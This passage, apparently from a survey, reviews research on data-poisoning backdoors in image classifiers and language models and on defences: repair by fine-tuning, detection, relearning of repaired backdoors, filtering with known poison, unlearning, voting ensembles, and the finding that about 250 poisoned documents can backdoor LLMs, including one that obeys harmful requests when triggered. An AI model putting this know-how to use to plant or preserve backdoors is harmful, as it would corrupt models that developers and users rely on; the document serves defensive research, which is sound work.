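Fine-tuning removed more backdoors as the trusted set grew, but the amount of training grew too. Xu and colleagues always made ten passes over the trusted set, so 100 times as many images meant 100 times as much training. In a separate test on eight models, they kept the trusted set at 5% and changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At a rate of 0.02, fine-tuning removed the backdoor from two models. At 0.05, it removed the backdoor from all eight, and accuracy fell by 4.3 points. The developer can thus remove more backdoors with the same images by changing the model more, but this makes the model less accurate.

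Whether a given change is enough depends on the attack. Using the *BackdoorBench* software, Xu and colleagues ran fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) on 11 models with the patch trigger, and all 33 attempts succeeded. Against four other attacks, the same three methods succeeded in 1 of 69 attempts. The original training also matters. When its learning rate did not decrease towards the end, only 15 of the 33 attempts against the patch trigger succeeded. These differences would not show up in the accuracy on clean images.

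Better coverage can make a backdoor harder to remove. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) compares trusted sets from the model's training distribution with synthetic images and images from other sources. Sets from the training distribution, particularly those filtered from the original training data, preserved accuracy well but sometimes failed to remove the backdoor. One likely reason is that the model already fits such images almost perfectly, so further training on them barely changes it.

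### When a repair counts as successful

Lukas and Kerschbaum define a robustness game in which a model's score is its clean accuracy minus its attack success rate, measured after any filtering, repair or changes to how the deployed model handles inputs. The attack success rate is the share of altered images that get the target label minus the share that really belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, a perfect model would correctly give the target label to 10% of the altered images, so its attack success rate would be 0.

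This score can reward a repair that leaves the model unsafe. Cutting the attack success rate from 99% to 40% greatly improves the score, but the attack still often works. In their experiments, Lukas and Kerschbaum therefore call a model repaired only if the attack success rate is at most 5%, and they allow clean accuracy to fall by no more than two percentage points.

Both limits are less strict than they look. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a content filter can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed 64% of the time. For a model with 95% accuracy, losing two percentage points means 40% more mistakes.

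During each repair, Lukas and Kerschbaum measured both rates every 50 steps on CIFAR-10 and every 200 on ImageNet. They report the lowest attack success rate within the two-point limit. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot tell when the attack success rate is lowest, so a real repair may do somewhat worse than the reported results.

Some repair methods lower accuracy by more than the two-point limit even when the model has no backdoor. Xu and colleagues applied several repairs to CIFAR-10 models trained on so little poison that no backdoor had formed. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.13 points on average, but I-BAU lowered it by 5.7. Anyone who repairs a model on suspicion alone risks such a loss, since the model may have no backdoor.

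Average accuracy can also hide large losses in single classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* reports a CIFAR-100 repair with D3 that reduced the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but one class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three repetitions. If C classes are equally common and one loses δ points, the average falls by only δ/C, and gains in other classes can cancel even that. An ImageNet classifier with 70% accuracy could fall to zero accuracy on 28 of its 1,000 classes and stay within the two-point limit.

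The developer would have trouble noticing these losses in class accuracy. A trusted set of one per cent of ImageNet has about 13 images per class, so the measured accuracy of a class can easily be off by 25 points. The developer also cannot check just a few likely classes, because *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* found that the losses were not confined to the attacker's target class and fell on different classes in different experiments.

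### The 2023 results

Lukas and Kerschbaum tested Pivotal Tuning and four older methods against six attacks. BadNets adds a small patch and changes the label. A-Blend and A-Patch change the label on only some of the images that carry the trigger, which makes the poison harder to separate from clean data. Adv, Refool and WaNet leave the labels correct and use adversarial noise, reflections and slight warping. The trusted sets were 1%, 2.5% and 5% of the training data, or 500 to 2,500 images for CIFAR-10 and about 13,000 to 64,000 for ImageNet. The table shows how many of the six attacks each method repaired under the 5% and two-point limits:

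| Method | CIFAR-10, 1% | CIFAR-10, 2.5% | CIFAR-10, 5% | ImageNet, 1% | ImageNet, 2.5% | ImageNet, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal Tuning | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| NAD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-Pruning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, Pivotal Tuning brought every attack down to 4% or less with 500 images. With the same images, weight decay left between 6% and 64%. On ImageNet with 1% trusted data, weight decay repaired one more attack than Pivotal Tuning did. These are the attack success rates for the two methods on ImageNet:

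| Attack | Before repair | Pivotal Tuning, 1% | Weight decay, 1% | Pivotal Tuning, 2.5% | Weight decay, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97% | 20% | 23% | 4% | 23% |
| A-Blend | 56% | 44% | 44% | 5% | 3% |
| A-Patch | 75% | 48% | 66% | 3% | 24% |
| Adv | 46% | 7% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Refool | 74% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| WaNet | 20% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% |

Neural Cleanse did better than either method against A-Patch with 1% trusted data, but still left 29%.

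Increasing the trusted data from 1% to 2.5% made Pivotal Tuning much more effective, although the additional images contained no triggers. The two-point limit on lost accuracy probably explains this. With 13 images per class, the method may reach that limit before it has changed the model enough to break the backdoor. With 32 per class, it can change the model further. The older methods gained much less from additional data. Fine-Pruning left the attack success rate of BadNets at 94% with 1% trusted data and 91% with 5%.

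The results in the two tables come from a single run for each combination of attack, method and trusted set, so small differences are weak evidence. Weight decay repaired two CIFAR-10 attacks with 2.5% trusted data and none with 5%, which may be chance. Some figures are also hard to reconcile. For example, A-Patch had an attack success rate of 75% on ImageNet before any repair, but 100% after Fine-Pruning.

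A more important caveat is that Lukas and Kerschbaum made the poisoned ImageNet models by fine-tuning clean pretrained models on poisoned data, because training large models from scratch would have cost too much. Pivotal Tuning assumes that a clean model with similar parameters to the poisoned one exists. For each of these models one certainly does, since the fine-tuning started from it. A developer who trains on a poisoned web scrape from the beginning has no clean starting model, so the assumption might not hold. The CIFAR-10 models are better evidence on this point because Lukas and Kerschbaum trained them from scratch.

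### More poison is harder to remove but easier to detect

An attacker can make a backdoor harder to repair by planting more poisoned examples. In one CIFAR-10 test, Lukas and Kerschbaum repaired a BadNets model trained on 10 poisoned images, and its accuracy fell by about one point. With 2,000 poisoned images, accuracy fell by nearly two points.

But more poison also makes the backdoor easier to detect. To measure this, they define a second game. The defender trains one model on partly poisoned data and another on clean data, then a coin flip decides which of them a detector examines. The detector has r trusted images and must say whether the model has a backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum score their own detector, calibrated trigger inversion, by its AUC (0.5 would be guessing). For BadNets they found:

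| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

They conclude that an attacker who can only poison data faces a dilemma. A repair easily removes the backdoor if there is little poison, but if there is a lot, the developer notices and can inspect the model, distrust its predictions of the target class or discard it. Previous work had studied repair and detection separately, which in their view made defences look weaker than they are.

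The ImageNet results with 1% trusted data mostly fit this argument. Pivotal Tuning left BadNets, A-Blend and A-Patch with success rates of 20% or more, but the detector's AUC was at least 0.95 for all three. WaNet was hard to detect, with an AUC of 0.63, but Pivotal Tuning reduced its success rate to 2%. Adv fits less well, because the detector's AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing, and Pivotal Tuning left the attack's success rate at 7%. Weight decay would have reduced that rate to 1%, but a developer who doesn't know about the attack has no reason to choose weight decay.

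Detection is also less useful to someone who trains on web data than to someone who can delete a downloaded model and choose another. A developer who discards a model after training it for 10,000 hours of computing time loses that work and still has to find the poisoned examples before training again.

Poisoning 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gave an attack a success rate of 99%. A detector with an AUC of 0.80 will rate a random clean model as more suspicious than a random backdoored one a fifth of the time, so the developer would have to rely on the repair.

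### CLIP and attacks designed to survive repair

Pivotal Tuning did worse on CLIP. Lukas and Kerschbaum poisoned OpenAI's published model by fine-tuning it, then tried to repair it with 1% trusted data. Most of the backdoors survived when the accuracy loss was limited to two points. Removing a backdoor completely lowered the model's 73% accuracy by up to eight points. The detector still reliably detected that the model had a backdoor.

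Researchers who proposed one repair also designed two attacks that survived it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even with 5% trusted data. One of these attacks, which only poisons data, teaches the model several small patterns separately and then uses many of them together. The repair weakens each pattern's link to the target class without breaking it, so the weak links add up when the patterns are combined. At least 35% of attacks still succeeded after the repair, although this attack was easy to detect.

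When the attacker controlled the training and packed the backdoor into a small part of the network, at least 75% of attacks still succeeded after the repair, and the detector's AUC was no higher than 0.66. Someone who publishes a finished model can do this, unlike someone who only posts images on the web. A trusted set therefore protects people who download models less than it protects developers who train their own.

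Lukas and Kerschbaum did not test attacks without a trigger, which make a model misclassify one particular image. The coverage argument is even stronger for these attacks, because the trusted examples give no information about the mistake unless they happen to include that image or one very similar to it.

### Whether larger models need more trusted data

Pivotal Tuning needed 500 trusted images on CIFAR-10 and about 32,000 on ImageNet. The number needed seems to grow with scale, but the two experiments differ in several ways, and the number to expect for a model trained on web data depends on which difference caused the increase.

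If the amount of trusted data needed grows in proportion to the training set, it should be stated as a percentage. The 2.5% that comes to 10 million pairs for CLIP would come to about 146 million for LAION-5B. At five seconds a pair, one person working full time would need about 100 years to check them, so the trusted set would no longer be small.

The number of classes explains the results at least as well, because Pivotal Tuning needs enough images of each class. It succeeded with 50 images per class on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it failed against four attacks with 13 per class and succeeded with 32. These results are consistent with a fixed minimum between 13 and 32 images per class. They don't show whether 20 per class would have been enough on CIFAR-10, because Lukas and Kerschbaum tested nothing smaller than 1% of the training data.

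A fixed number of trusted images per class would help a developer with a narrow task. At 32 images per class, someone who uses CLIP only to distinguish ten kinds of traffic sign would need 320. But that trusted set would cover only those ten kinds, and the repair could make the model worse at everything else. To protect all 500,000 search terms that OpenAI used to collect CLIP's training data, the developer would need 16 million images at 32 per term.

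Backdoors may also be harder to remove from larger models. Lukas and Kerschbaum used ImageNet to test ResNet-18 and CLIP, and the backdoors in CLIP, the much larger model, were harder to remove. A larger network may have more ways to classify the trusted images correctly while keeping the backdoor. However, the two models also differ in design and original training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

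Finally, Lukas and Kerschbaum used more poison on ImageNet. For BadNets, A-Blend and A-Patch, they planted 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and 4,000 in ImageNet, about three times the share of the dataset. More poison makes a backdoor harder to remove, so the stronger attacks may be part of the reason ImageNet models needed more trusted data. An experiment to separate these causes would have to vary the number of classes, the size of the dataset, the model and the amount of poison one at a time.

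More recent tests confirm that repair is difficult on ImageNet. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences for their 2025 review. On CIFAR-100, NAD gave the best results overall, with an average attack success rate of around 25%. On ImageNet, every defence except META-SIFT either left the backdoor working or ruined the model, and NAD and I-BAU severely reduced accuracy. META-SIFT, which selects clean data instead of repairing a model, kept accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%, with an attack success rate of at most 1%.

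In the 2023 experiments, NAD left most of the backdoors in place on ImageNet. The two findings are compatible because Lukas and Kerschbaum stopped each repair once the model had lost two points of accuracy. Abad and colleagues did not test Pivotal Tuning, so their results neither confirm nor contradict its success on ImageNet.

### Repaired models can relearn the backdoor

A low attack success rate does not prove that the backdoor is gone. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired poisoned models until their attack success rates were very low. They then trained the models for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and were given the attacker's label. For models originally trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, fewer than 25 of the 1,000 images had the trigger.

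The repaired models quickly relearned the backdoor from 1,000 images. For two of the best repair methods, the attack success rate rose again by an average of about 82 points after the one based on pruning and 85 points after the one based on fine-tuning. Models that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same images, so the repaired models must have kept some of the original backdoor that the usual measurements did not detect.

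This is a practical problem for developers who keep updating a model with new web data. If the attacker's images are still online, a later scrape may include some of them, and a number too small to plant a backdoor in a clean model could restore one in a repaired model. The developer would have to filter every future batch of training data, even after a repair that appeared to work.

Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the repaired model, by making small changes to images that already contained the trigger. This raised the attack success rate by 66 percentage points on average. They designed the changes using a copy of the repaired model that had relearned the backdoor. An attacker who does not know which repair method the developer used would have more difficulty, because changes designed for one method worked on models repaired with other methods only 32% of the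 time on average.

To find out why the backdoor returned so easily, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each poisoned model W₀ with those of its repaired version W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

The mixture is the repaired model at t = 1 and the poisoned model at t = 0. With the usual methods, the attack success rate rose by more than 20 points once the poisoned model made up more than half of the mixture. Min and colleagues conclude that these methods leave the repaired model too close to the poisoned one.

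The same problem may affect Pivotal Tuning, which keeps the repaired parameters close to the poisoned ones to preserve accuracy. Min and colleagues did not test this method. Closeness in parameters may not have the same effect here, because another term in Pivotal Tuning's loss pushes the model's internal responses away from those of the original. But the 2023 experiments on Pivotal Tuning measured only whether the trigger still worked after the repair, not how easily the model could relearn it.

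One type of repair did last. Min and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models on images that contained the real trigger but had correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, this reduced the average attack success rate from 99% to 1.3%, and the rate was 2.2% after the attempt to restore the backdoor. In the mixing test, the backdoor stayed inactive until the poisoned model made up more than 80% of the mixture. Correctly labeled images with the trigger work where ordinary trusted images fail because they cover the inputs on which the clean and backdoored models disagree.

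Developers rarely have the real trigger, so Min and colleagues also propose a method that uses a reconstructed one. It computes each training step at a point between the current model and the poisoned one, where the backdoor is stronger, which pushes the current model further from the poisoned one. In the same CIFAR-10 test, the attack success rate was 2.2% after the repair and 4.6% after the attempt to restore the backdoor, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. One attack on Tiny ImageNet still recovered to a 14% success rate. The method also depends on a good reconstruction of the trigger, which Neural Cleanse often failed to provide in the 2023 experiments. To get the real trigger, a developer has to find at least some of the poisoned examples.

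## Defences that use known bad examples, or no trusted examples

A developer can learn what an attack looks like from a few confirmed poisoned examples, but not from any number of clean ones. Some defences therefore use known poison in place of most or all of the usual trusted set. Others use no verified examples, clean or poisoned, and instead limit how much any small group of training examples can affect the model. These defences still rely on assumptions about the poison, the attacker's resources or the dates on the data.

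### Comparing images with known poison

SAGE, the 2026 filter by Han and colleagues, needs only 22 verified examples on CIFAR-10, two poisoned and 20 clean (two from each class). All 22 come from the suspect training data, and an expert has to determine which are poisoned.

A classifier trained on 22 examples would overfit, so SAGE does not train on them at all. A network that has already learned from a different dataset, CIFAR-100, turns each image into a vector. SAGE then estimates the probability that image i is poisoned from its similarity to each verified example j:

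ĝᵢ = Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) · gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j))

Both sums run over the verified examples, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and sim is the cosine between the two vectors. The number τ controls how much the most similar examples dominate. SAGE discards the image if ĝᵢ is at least 0.5.

Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all the clean ones. Each poisoned example then counts about 49 times as much as each clean one, so ĝᵢ is 0.83 and SAGE discards the image. If the similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.6, ĝᵢ would be 0.27 and the image would stay. The result also depends heavily on τ. Han and colleagues report a learned value of about 13 in one test of their settings and about 3.5 in another, and at 3.5 the first image would score only 0.22 and stay.

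The network learns τ and its own weights on CIFAR-100, using the same formula to predict the class of some images from their similarity to others. This training takes about 30 minutes, after which SAGE can check 50,000 images in four minutes. SAGE therefore also needs a second, fully labelled dataset, and it works only if a network trained to separate classes can also separate poisoned images from clean ones. Han and colleagues warn that this may fail on images unlike those in CIFAR-100, such as medical scans.

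They tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 with the same three triggerless attacks they used to test META-SIFT. Each attack planted 500 poisoned images and was run at three strengths, with 20 trials per setting. In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Between 35% and 51% of the discarded images were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence, and in at most 5% after SAGE filtered the data. With 20 trials, 5% is a single success, and even zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

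Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points, with the largest losses when Han and colleagues trained the final model from scratch. Discarding images was probably not the main cause of those losses, because accuracy fell about as much with another filter in the same test that removed only about 200 images.

On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of the 250 poisoned images, but the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, or from six successful trials to two.

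SAGE was less effective against backdoors. Han and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with four attacks that leave the labels correct, and compared SAGE with several filters, including FLARE:

| Attack | Success without defence | Success after SAGE | Accuracy after SAGE | Success after FLARE | Accuracy after FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 53.6% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 94.9% | 7.0% | 55.1% |
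| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% | 10.2% | 45.9% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 94.0% | 7.2% | 49.4% |

FLARE stopped more of the attacks but made the model nearly useless. SAGE kept the model accurate, but none of its results would meet the 5% limit that Lukas and Kerschbaum set for a successful repair.

### The cost of finding two poisoned images

Han and colleagues argue that verifying a few dozen examples takes much less effort than verifying the hundreds or thousands that other defences assume. They did not measure this effort, and in their experiments they already knew which images were poisoned, whereas a developer has to find them.

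If 1% of the data is poisoned, an expert who inspects random images will need to check about 200 to find two poisoned ones. At ten minutes per image, that takes 33 hours. By then the expert will also have verified about 198 clean images, and some of the defences that SAGE is meant to replace need fewer than that. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the expert would have to check about 20,000 images, which would take more than a year and a half of full-time work. Faster inspection would not help much, because annotators miss most poisoned images whose labels are correct.

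SAGE makes more sense if the developer learns about the poison in some other way. Han and colleagues mention data forensics and incident response, which can turn up poisoned examples during an investigation that would have happened anyway. But examples found this way may not be typical of the rest. Han and colleagues note that an attacker could make the poisoned images less similar to each other, though this would probably make each one less effective. They have not tested this, or what happens if an expert mistakenly verifies a poisoned image as clean.

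The clean examples also need to cover every class. With two clean examples from each class, SAGE needed two poisoned examples to find most of the poison, and it wrongly removed about 200 clean images. When Han and colleagues chose the clean examples at random, SAGE needed about five poisoned examples and wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

### Removing the effect of poison that nobody has found

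A developer who discovers some poison after training a model wants to undo the damage from all of it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) defines this problem. The defender has the trained model, the training data and a random sample of the manipulated examples. The goal is to make the model accurate on inputs the manipulation affects, such as images with the trigger, without making it worse on others.

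Researchers originally developed unlearning for privacy. When someone asks a company to delete their data, the ideal result is a model retrained without it. This ideal doesn't work for poisoned data, because the retrained model still learns from every poisoned example the developer missed.

In their 2024 experiments, Goel and colleagues planted 500 images with a small white trigger in CIFAR-10, making up 1% of the data. Retraining without the identified images did not help until the developer had identified at least 80% of them, which still leaves 100 poisoned images in the data. Lukas and Kerschbaum had found that a similar attack succeeded 99% of the time with 20 poisoned images, so a developer who relies on retraining may have to find nearly all of the poison.

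One existing method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the backdoor when the developer had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. It shrinks the weights to which the loss is much more sensitive on the identified images than on the rest of the data. The method lowered accuracy on other inputs by 8.9 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 3.3 for CIFAR-100.

The method failed completely in a second test, where Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. They found that a few weights were up to 800 times as important for the poisoned images as for the others, while the highest ratio for the swapped labels was below 200. A backdoor seems to depend on a few weights that the method can find, whereas confusion between cats and dogs seems to be spread across the network. None of the methods they tested solved both problems when 80% or less of the bad data was known.

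Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, claim that their method, RELOAD, works when only 10% of the corrupted data is known. It has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on all the training data and subtract the gradient on the data that remain after removing the identified examples. The difference is the gradient on the identified examples alone.
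2. Change the weights by one step in the direction that increases the loss on those examples.
3. Reset the weights whose gradient on the identified examples is small relative to their gradient on all the data. A small gradient suggests that the weight already fits these examples well.
4. Fine-tune the model on the remaining data.

Newatia and colleagues planted 100 poisoned images in their CIFAR-10 backdoor test, so a developer who knew 10% of them knew ten. RELOAD corrected the model better than the older methods when few of the images were known. This is surprising because RELOAD's last step trains on the other 90. Min and colleagues found that repaired models relearned a backdoor from fewer than 25 images with the trigger. However, those images were up to 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, while the 90 are only about 0.2% of the data in RELOAD's last step. A test with more poison would show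 whether RELOAD's success depends on this low share.

RELOAD was not the best method in every test. In a backdoor test on CIFAR-100, it did worse than an older method that trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the identified examples. However, the older method took much more computation and had done poorly in the 2024 tests.

Corrective unlearning also needs the identified examples to be representative of all the bad data. If two attackers poisoned the data and the developer found only one attacker's images, the developer has little reason to expect unlearning to remove the other attacker's backdoor.

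### Teaching the model the corruption and subtracting it

Someone who downloads a model usually has none of its training data, and so cannot identify any of the poisoned examples. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose a repair for this case called CUTS. The defender collects a small set of similar images, known as the proxy set, and deliberately corrupts all of them in the way the original data are thought to have been corrupted. The defender then fine-tunes a copy of the model on the proxy set, which makes the fault worse, and moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction:

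θ_repaired = θ − α · (θ_proxy − θ)

Here θ are the original weights and θ_proxy are those of the copy. For a backdoor, the defender picks the smallest α that lowers the attack success rate on the proxy set to 1%. The defender needs no clean examples at any stage.

Mozafari and colleagues tested this on CLIP models they had fine-tuned on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They scored each repair by multiplying clean accuracy by the share of triggered images that did not get the attacker's label. CUTS scored 90.3% on average, close to the 94.5% of models trained only on the clean data. Fine-tuning on clean versions of the proxy images scored zero, because the backdoor still worked almost every time.

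However, the proxy images carried the same trigger as the poisoned training data. Mozafari and colleagues say the defender needs to know only the type of corruption, but for a backdoor this means knowing the actual trigger and the target class. A defender who knows only that someone planted a small patch would first have to reconstruct it, and would face the same difficulties as Neural Cleanse and similar methods.

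For wrong labels, knowing the type of corruption can be enough to improve a model. On Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with many labelling errors, Mozafari and colleagues gave 1,000 images random labels and used them as the proxy set. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.3%. Fine-tuning on the same number of correctly labelled images raised it to 71.6%, so a clean set was still more useful.

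CUTS also assumes that the model stores the corruption in roughly one direction of its weights, separate from what it learned from clean data. Mozafari and colleagues found that this holds better for extensively pretrained models. For networks trained from scratch on data with wrong labels, CUTS recovered only about a third of the lost accuracy on average.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

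A developer with no verified examples can limit each training example's influence to one of many models. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k groups, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote on every input.

A hash function assigns each example to a group based only on its content, so adding a poisoned image cannot move other images to different groups. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same group always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images and fix the random seeds. An attacker who adds or removes one example can then change only one model and its vote.

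Suppose 250 models classify a photograph, and 140 vote "stop", 80 vote "speed limit" and 30 vote "warning". "Stop" leads by 60 votes. Each vote that the attacker moves from "stop" to "speed limit" reduces the lead by two, so it takes 30 changes to produce a tie. In general, the prediction is certain to stay the same for up to

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

added or removed examples, where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and for a rival class. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The developer computes this for every rival and takes the lowest result, which here is 30 or 29. Altering an existing image counts as removing one example and adding another, so the photograph is safe against only half as many alterations.

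The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples look like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. But the developer has to count the votes on the actual input image, because a wide margin for a photograph of a stop sign does not guarantee the answer for the same photograph with a yellow square added. The guarantee also means only that poisoning did not change the answer, which may still be wrong for other reasons.

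This works only when very few examples are poisoned. In the 2020 experiments, at least half of the test images had a guarantee against more than 500 added images on MNIST, 20 on a set of German traffic signs, and nine on CIFAR-10. Nine images are 0.018% of CIFAR-10's training data.

Splitting the data into more groups lets the vote tolerate more poisoned examples but leaves each model with less to learn from. Even a unanimous vote among k models tolerates at most k/2 changes to the data. Tolerating the 40,000 images that someone could have controlled in LAION-400M for $60 a year would therefore require at least 80,000 models, each trained on about 5,000 image-text pairs. Models like CLIP could hardly learn much from so few pairs. Training many small models need not take more computation than training one on all the data, but every prediction requires running all of them, unless they share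 most of their layers.

Defences may not be able to do much better without further assumptions. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general upper limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, voting among models that learn as efficiently as possible comes within a constant factor of that limit.

A developer who trusts the images but not the labels can get stronger guarantees. Levine and Feizi train each model on all the images without labels, plus the labels for its own group of images. At least half of the CIFAR-10 test images had a guarantee against more than 300 changed labels. This method does not help against an attacker who can post new images.

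### Trusting dates instead of examples

On the web, an attacker can often add thousands of examples as easily as ten, so an assumed limit on their number may not hold. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit the attacker's time instead. They assume that every example is dated when it became available and that the attacker cannot forge this date. An attacker who starts in May can then add any number of examples dated May or later, but none dated earlier.

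A poisoning attack can be measured by its earliness, how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, the time between its first and last poisoned examples. One defence trains a new model in each period, such as a month, on the data from the latest n periods. The k newest models then vote on each input.

Suppose n is 1 and k is 24. An attack that began no more than eight months before the end of data collection can affect only the eight newest models. If 13 of the 16 older models classify a headline as "politics" and three as "travel", the attacker can get at most 11 votes for "travel", however many headlines they poison, so "politics" still wins. When n is larger, each month of poison affects several models. An attack lasting τ months can change up to τ + n − 1 votes, so protection against long attacks gets weaker.

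Wang and Feizi tested this on the task of sorting headlines into 41 categories, using about 192,000 headlines from the American news site HuffPost, published between 2012 and 2017. A single model trained on the latest month was 54.1% accurate, and voting lowered this only slightly. With 24 models, the defence guaranteed correct answers for a sizeable share of headlines against attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

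A developer who already updates the model every month has to do little extra training, since each update requires only one new model. Older models are less useful for subjects that change quickly, though. For world news, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 25.6% when a single model was trained on the latest 12 months of data instead of the latest month. To limit the computation needed for prediction, the experiment used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, as a shared base for all the models and trained only a separate final layer for each. The guarantee does not cover poison in RoBERTa's training data, so the developer has to trust that model separately.

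A patient attacker can still succeed by planting examples for several years before using them. The dates may also be unreliable. Wang and Feizi suggest using the upload dates on websites, but whoever buys a lapsed domain can display any date there. Similarly, a picture downloaded in 2026 from a 2021 image list may be less than five years old. Wang and Feizi also suggest recording when the developer first saw each file, which is safer. But a developer who downloads the whole dataset in one month would have to give every example the same date, and all the data would go to a single model.

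## Trusted data for language models

Most of the defences described so far protect image classifiers, which learn from an image and a separate label. A language model learns from text alone. It splits each document into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Training minimises

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

over all the tokens xₜ in the training data. The right answer at each position is whatever the document says next. If a web page says that antibiotics cure colds, the right answer after "antibiotics cure" is "colds", and the loss is lower when the model predicts that word. An annotator who checked this label against the page would find no mistake.

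Correct labels therefore tell a developer very little about a text. When developers call a text trusted, they may mean that it is true, that it is well written, that nobody has altered it, or that it shows how the model should behave. Many texts have some of these qualities and lack others:

| Text | True | Well written | Unaltered | Shows wanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 1970 textbook page that blames stomach ulcers on stress | No | Yes | Yes | No |
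| A misspelt forum post with the right dose of a medicine | Yes | No | Yes | Only in substance |
| An encyclopedia article to which a stranger has added a correct date | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clear, accurate instructions for making a nerve agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A contractor's polite sample reply that names the wrong capital of Australia | No | Yes | Yes | Only in tone |

How well trusted text counteracts poison depends on the kind of poison. Accurate pages about ulcers address the same question as an old textbook that gets the answer wrong, so adding more of them makes the model more likely to answer correctly. A backdoor is harder to counteract because trusted text without the trigger doesn't cover the inputs on which the model misbehaves.

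### About 250 documents

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500 and varied the amount of clean text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smallest models on half as much and twice as much text. With three random seeds per combination, they trained 72 models in total.

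The backdoor made the model write gibberish when it saw a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the short trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues tested a model by having it continue other documents with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so gibberish scores very high. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

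The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text gave it no noticeable protection.

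At such low poisoning rates, a trusted set of 1,000 documents drawn at random would very probably be clean. Filtering the training data is harder. To reduce 250 poisoned documents to 100, the number at which the attack failed, a filter must remove 60% of them. It must remove 96% if the attacker plants 2,500, and 99.6% if the attacker plants 25,000.

Souly and colleagues also tested a second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In a third test, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contain a trigger. A formula they fitted to the results implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset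 of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000, but they caution that other formulas might fit the same results.

### Clean training and corrective examples

Further training on clean text weakened these backdoors, but slowly. The German backdoor in Pythia faded over at least 1,700 more training steps, and how quickly it faded depended on how the poison had been spread through the earlier data. In the Llama experiments, a backdoor learned at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after about 100,000 examples.

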